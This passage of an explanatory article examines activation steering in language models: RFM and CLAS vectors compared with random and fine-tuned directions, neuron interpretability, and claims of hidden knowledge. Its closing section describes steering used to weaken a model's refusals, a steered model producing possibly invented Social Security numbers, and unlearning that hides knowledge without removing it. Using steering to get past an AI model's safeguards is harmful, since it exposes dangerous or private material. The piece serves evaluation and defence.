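| Step-by-step maths | 52.0 | 50.0 | 56.5 |
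| Positive film reviews | 76.5 | 36.5 | 33.8 |
| Short summaries | 33.0 | 5.8 | 1.3 |
| Obscure vocabulary | 70.3 | 7.0 | 10.8 |

A random direction contains no information about Chinese, yet it did at least as well as the RFM vector on translation. The model could already translate, and the ten sample answers used to learn the strengths provided the information about when to steer. Random directions mostly failed on style, perhaps because a style has to affect every word choice, whereas a model that has started an answer in Chinese tends to continue in Chinese.

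Successful steering with learned strengths is therefore not evidence that the direction represents the concept. Steering with a fixed strength, as in the *Science* study, is better evidence. At a fixed strength, RFM vectors raised accuracy by an average of 43 points, and random vectors raised it by only 5. But there were exceptions, such as a random vector that raised the score for avoiding repetition by 31.5 points, so each task needs its own comparison with random directions.

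Side effects can also distinguish a concept vector from a random one. When Hsu and colleagues steered towards step-by-step maths with learned strengths, random directions lowered average accuracy across all 11 tasks by 11 to 13 points on every model, and RFM vectors did less damage on every model. RFM vectors had no such consistent advantage when they steered towards refusing toxic requests.

### Directions learned by fine-tuning

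The fine-tuning methods LoRA and ReFT also learn a direction at each block, and both steered well on most tasks. To find out whether these directions also detect concepts, Hsu and colleagues projected activations onto them and trained a simple linear predictor on the result. These are the ranges of accuracy across the four models, where guessing gives about 50%:

| Direction | Average over blocks | Best block |
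|---|---|---|
| RFM | 93.0–97.2% | 97.9–99.4% |
| LoRA | 69.8–74.4% | 89.6–97.4% |
| ReFT | 68.2–73.8% | 88.8–96.2% |
| Random | 65.8–68.4% | 86.9–94.8% |

Random directions do surprisingly well here, probably because the prompts with and without the concept differ in so many ways that almost any direction picks up some of the difference. The directions learned by fine-tuning are only slightly better.

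The RFM and LoRA directions are also nearly perpendicular. For each task and model, their average absolute cosine similarity was between 0.01 and 0.05, while two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions would average about 0.01. LoRA and ReFT learned from the same sample answers, but the average similarity between their directions was never more than 0.14. All three methods still produced similar behaviour on most tasks.

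More than one direction can steer a model toward the same behaviour. If nearly perpendicular vectors can all make a model write C++, success with one of them can't show which direction, if any, the model uses when a user asks for C++.

The detection test does favour the RFM, whose vectors came from labelled prompts of the same kind as the test prompts. LoRA and ReFT had no such labels. Each also learns a second list of numbers that sets how strongly to push, much like the sensing vector in CLAS. Hsu and colleagues tested only the directions of the push, so the second lists could still contain information about the concept.

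### How much of the structure do languages and models share?

The best evidence that concept vectors capture something general is that they work outside the setting where researchers found them. For example, vectors from English prompts steer a model in other languages. However, *Improving Multilingual Language Models by Aligning Representations through Steering* (2025) reports that a vector transfers less well between languages the more differently the model represents them.

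*Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts* (2025) tested 11 concepts, including honesty and harmlessness, and found that vectors from one model could steer another, although the researchers had to tune the steering strength by hand. This suggests that different models arrange their concepts in at least partly similar ways.

But the models may share mostly the relationships between concepts. *From Stories to Features* (2026) applied each model's readout to its concept vectors and compared the 20 words that each vector promoted most. For the same concept in two models, the lists had an average overlap of 0.028, or about one word in 20, which is far above the 0.001 expected by chance but still small. For "international agreements", the top words in a Qwen model included "mutual" and "jointly", while those in a Llama model included "agree",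 "common" and the German fragment "gemeins". The similarities between concepts matched more closely across models.

Chris Olah of Anthropic proposed in 2024 that in a linear representation, the sum of two concept vectors should represent both concepts at once, and a longer vector should represent a more intense concept. In the preprint, mixing concepts produced dishonest answers in verse, which fits the first idea. Its product reviews of graded intensity fit the second.

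Hewitt challenges both. Besides the single vector that steered towards four tasks at four strengths, Hewitt trained two vectors that each steered towards their own task but whose sum steered towards a third, unrelated task. These vectors could be called artificial because they were trained to behave this way, but Hewitt replies that averages of activations aren't obviously more natural, and invites critics to define "natural" precisely.

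The objection still partly applies to the RFM vectors, because nobody trained them to combine badly. Hewitt also accepts that some directions may behave linearly. But the experiments show that we can't assume how a model will respond to a sum of vectors, and a few good samples combining two concepts don't establish a rule.

Some known exceptions to linearity matter less for steering than others. The circle of weekdays takes two dimensions, but a linear predictor can still identify the day. According to Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, most interpretability work could adapt to such features with little change. Hewitt cites a harder case, in which small recurrent networks stored positions in a sequence in onion-like layers. A single direction can't capture such a representation, but nobody has shown that large language models use one like it for the kinds of concepts in the *Science*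 study.

### The debate about individual neurons

Each block's small neural network contains thousands of neurons. A neuron calculates a strength from a token's list of numbers, multiplies a fixed vector by that strength, and adds the result to the block's output. Many researchers gave up on interpreting neurons one at a time because each seemed to respond to several unrelated things, and superposition was the usual explanation. This was a large part of why they turned to sparse autoencoders.

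In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the evidence. Cammarata estimates that in a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative strengths separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs. An apparently random mixture is often a concept that grew during training. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", then the phrase "do it yourself". Cammarata warns that the percentages come from a preliminary audit and depend on how one treats weak responses and what counts as one job.

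*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, supports part of this. It looked at what neurons contribute to the output, not only what triggers them. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. For example, one neuron in the 8-billion-parameter Llama promotes the word "John" in two seemingly unrelated contexts, text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and text about who wrote the last of the four Gospels.

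Readable neurons don't necessarily make a model easy to read. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) kept only the strongest neurons, about 8% of those in the parts of a model that were active on each token, and the model's prediction error rose by just 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same limit to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number, and the largest Gemma 3 model needed about 20 times as many per token as the smallest.

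These findings weaken the argument that researchers need an autoencoder before they can interpret a model's parts, but they don't refute concept vectors. Each neuron adds a vector of its own, and the direction for a broad concept such as fear of marriage could be the combined output of many neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a single fact wrong, though those neurons are generally related to the fact.

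The neuron work also helps explain why random directions can steer. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector". CLAS has almost the same form. It calculates a strength from the activation and multiplies a fixed vector by that strength, which in effect adds one new neuron to every block. Even if the new neurons' vectors are random, training can choose when and how strongly each one is active, so it has many ways to reach the desired answer.

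Researchers could also test the claim about use by finding the neurons that add most to the model's activations along the "fear of marriage" vector when an unsteered model plays someone afraid of marriage, and switching them off. If the fear disappeared from the model's answers but it could still play someone afraid of buttons, that would be much stronger evidence for the claim than any steered answer.

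### Do models know more than they express?

In a weak sense, models certainly contain more information than their answers express. Any answer includes only a small part of what the model could have written, and predictors can detect information in the activations that is missing from the answer. Radhakrishnan makes the stronger claim that the method can activate concepts "in ways that prompting cannot give you answers to".

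Most of the 512 concepts can't support that claim, because their vectors come from prompts that ask the model to play a role. If the model couldn't respond to the request, there would be nothing useful to extract.

Hsu and colleagues also ran the unsteered models with prompts that clearly asked for each behaviour, which allows a more direct comparison. Over the ten tasks other than answering harmful requests, the Qwen model averaged 86.8% with these prompts and 86.3% with CLAS. The smallest Llama averaged 55.9% with prompts and 58.3% with CLAS. On most of these tasks, then, steering produced behaviour that the model would also produce on request. Refusing toxic requests was an exception, with CLAS scoring between 86% and 100% on the four models and prompts only between 44% and 68%, though differently worded prompts might have done better.

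The evidence from detection is also weaker than it looks, since a rule based on answer length nearly matched the trained predictors on HaluEval's questions. A further problem for the idea that models "know more than they know" is that a predictor can combine information that the model never combines itself, in which case some of the knowledge is in the predictor.

A convincing test would start with questions that a model gets wrong no matter how they are worded. If steering the model with a vector at a fixed coefficient then produced the right answers to new questions of that kind, and steering with random vectors didn't, the model would have had knowledge that prompting failed to elicit.

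### Safety findings and open models

Steering can weaken a model's refusals, so a model that refuses to give information may still have it. But the answers a steered model gives may be invented. The preprint reports that a steered model produced ten Social Security numbers in a row and that online verification services found all of them valid. UC San Diego later said it was unclear whether the numbers were real or fabricated. A service that checks only whether a number follows the official pattern would accept an invented number that fits it. To show that the model had memorised private data, someone would have to match a number to the right person.

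An attacker can steer an open model with any vector that works, whether or not the model itself uses that vector. The developer should therefore find out before release what the model can produce under steering, because nobody can recall the weights afterwards. Experts have to check whether the steered answers are correct, since steered models often make things up.

MIT News reports that the method could also help find and minimise vulnerabilities. Steering a model away from a harmful concept would protect a service that the developer runs, but users of an open model can leave the steering out. Changing the weights to block one known direction may not be enough either, because nearly perpendicular directions can produce the same behaviour.

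Training a model to forget dangerous material is a more lasting remedy only if the training removes the material. Shone and Dunlap examined public models trained to forget cybersecurity knowledge and found that most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A developer who relies on one of these methods should have access to the model's activations when testing it, because the model may give the same wrong answers in a chat window whether the knowledge is hidden or gone.
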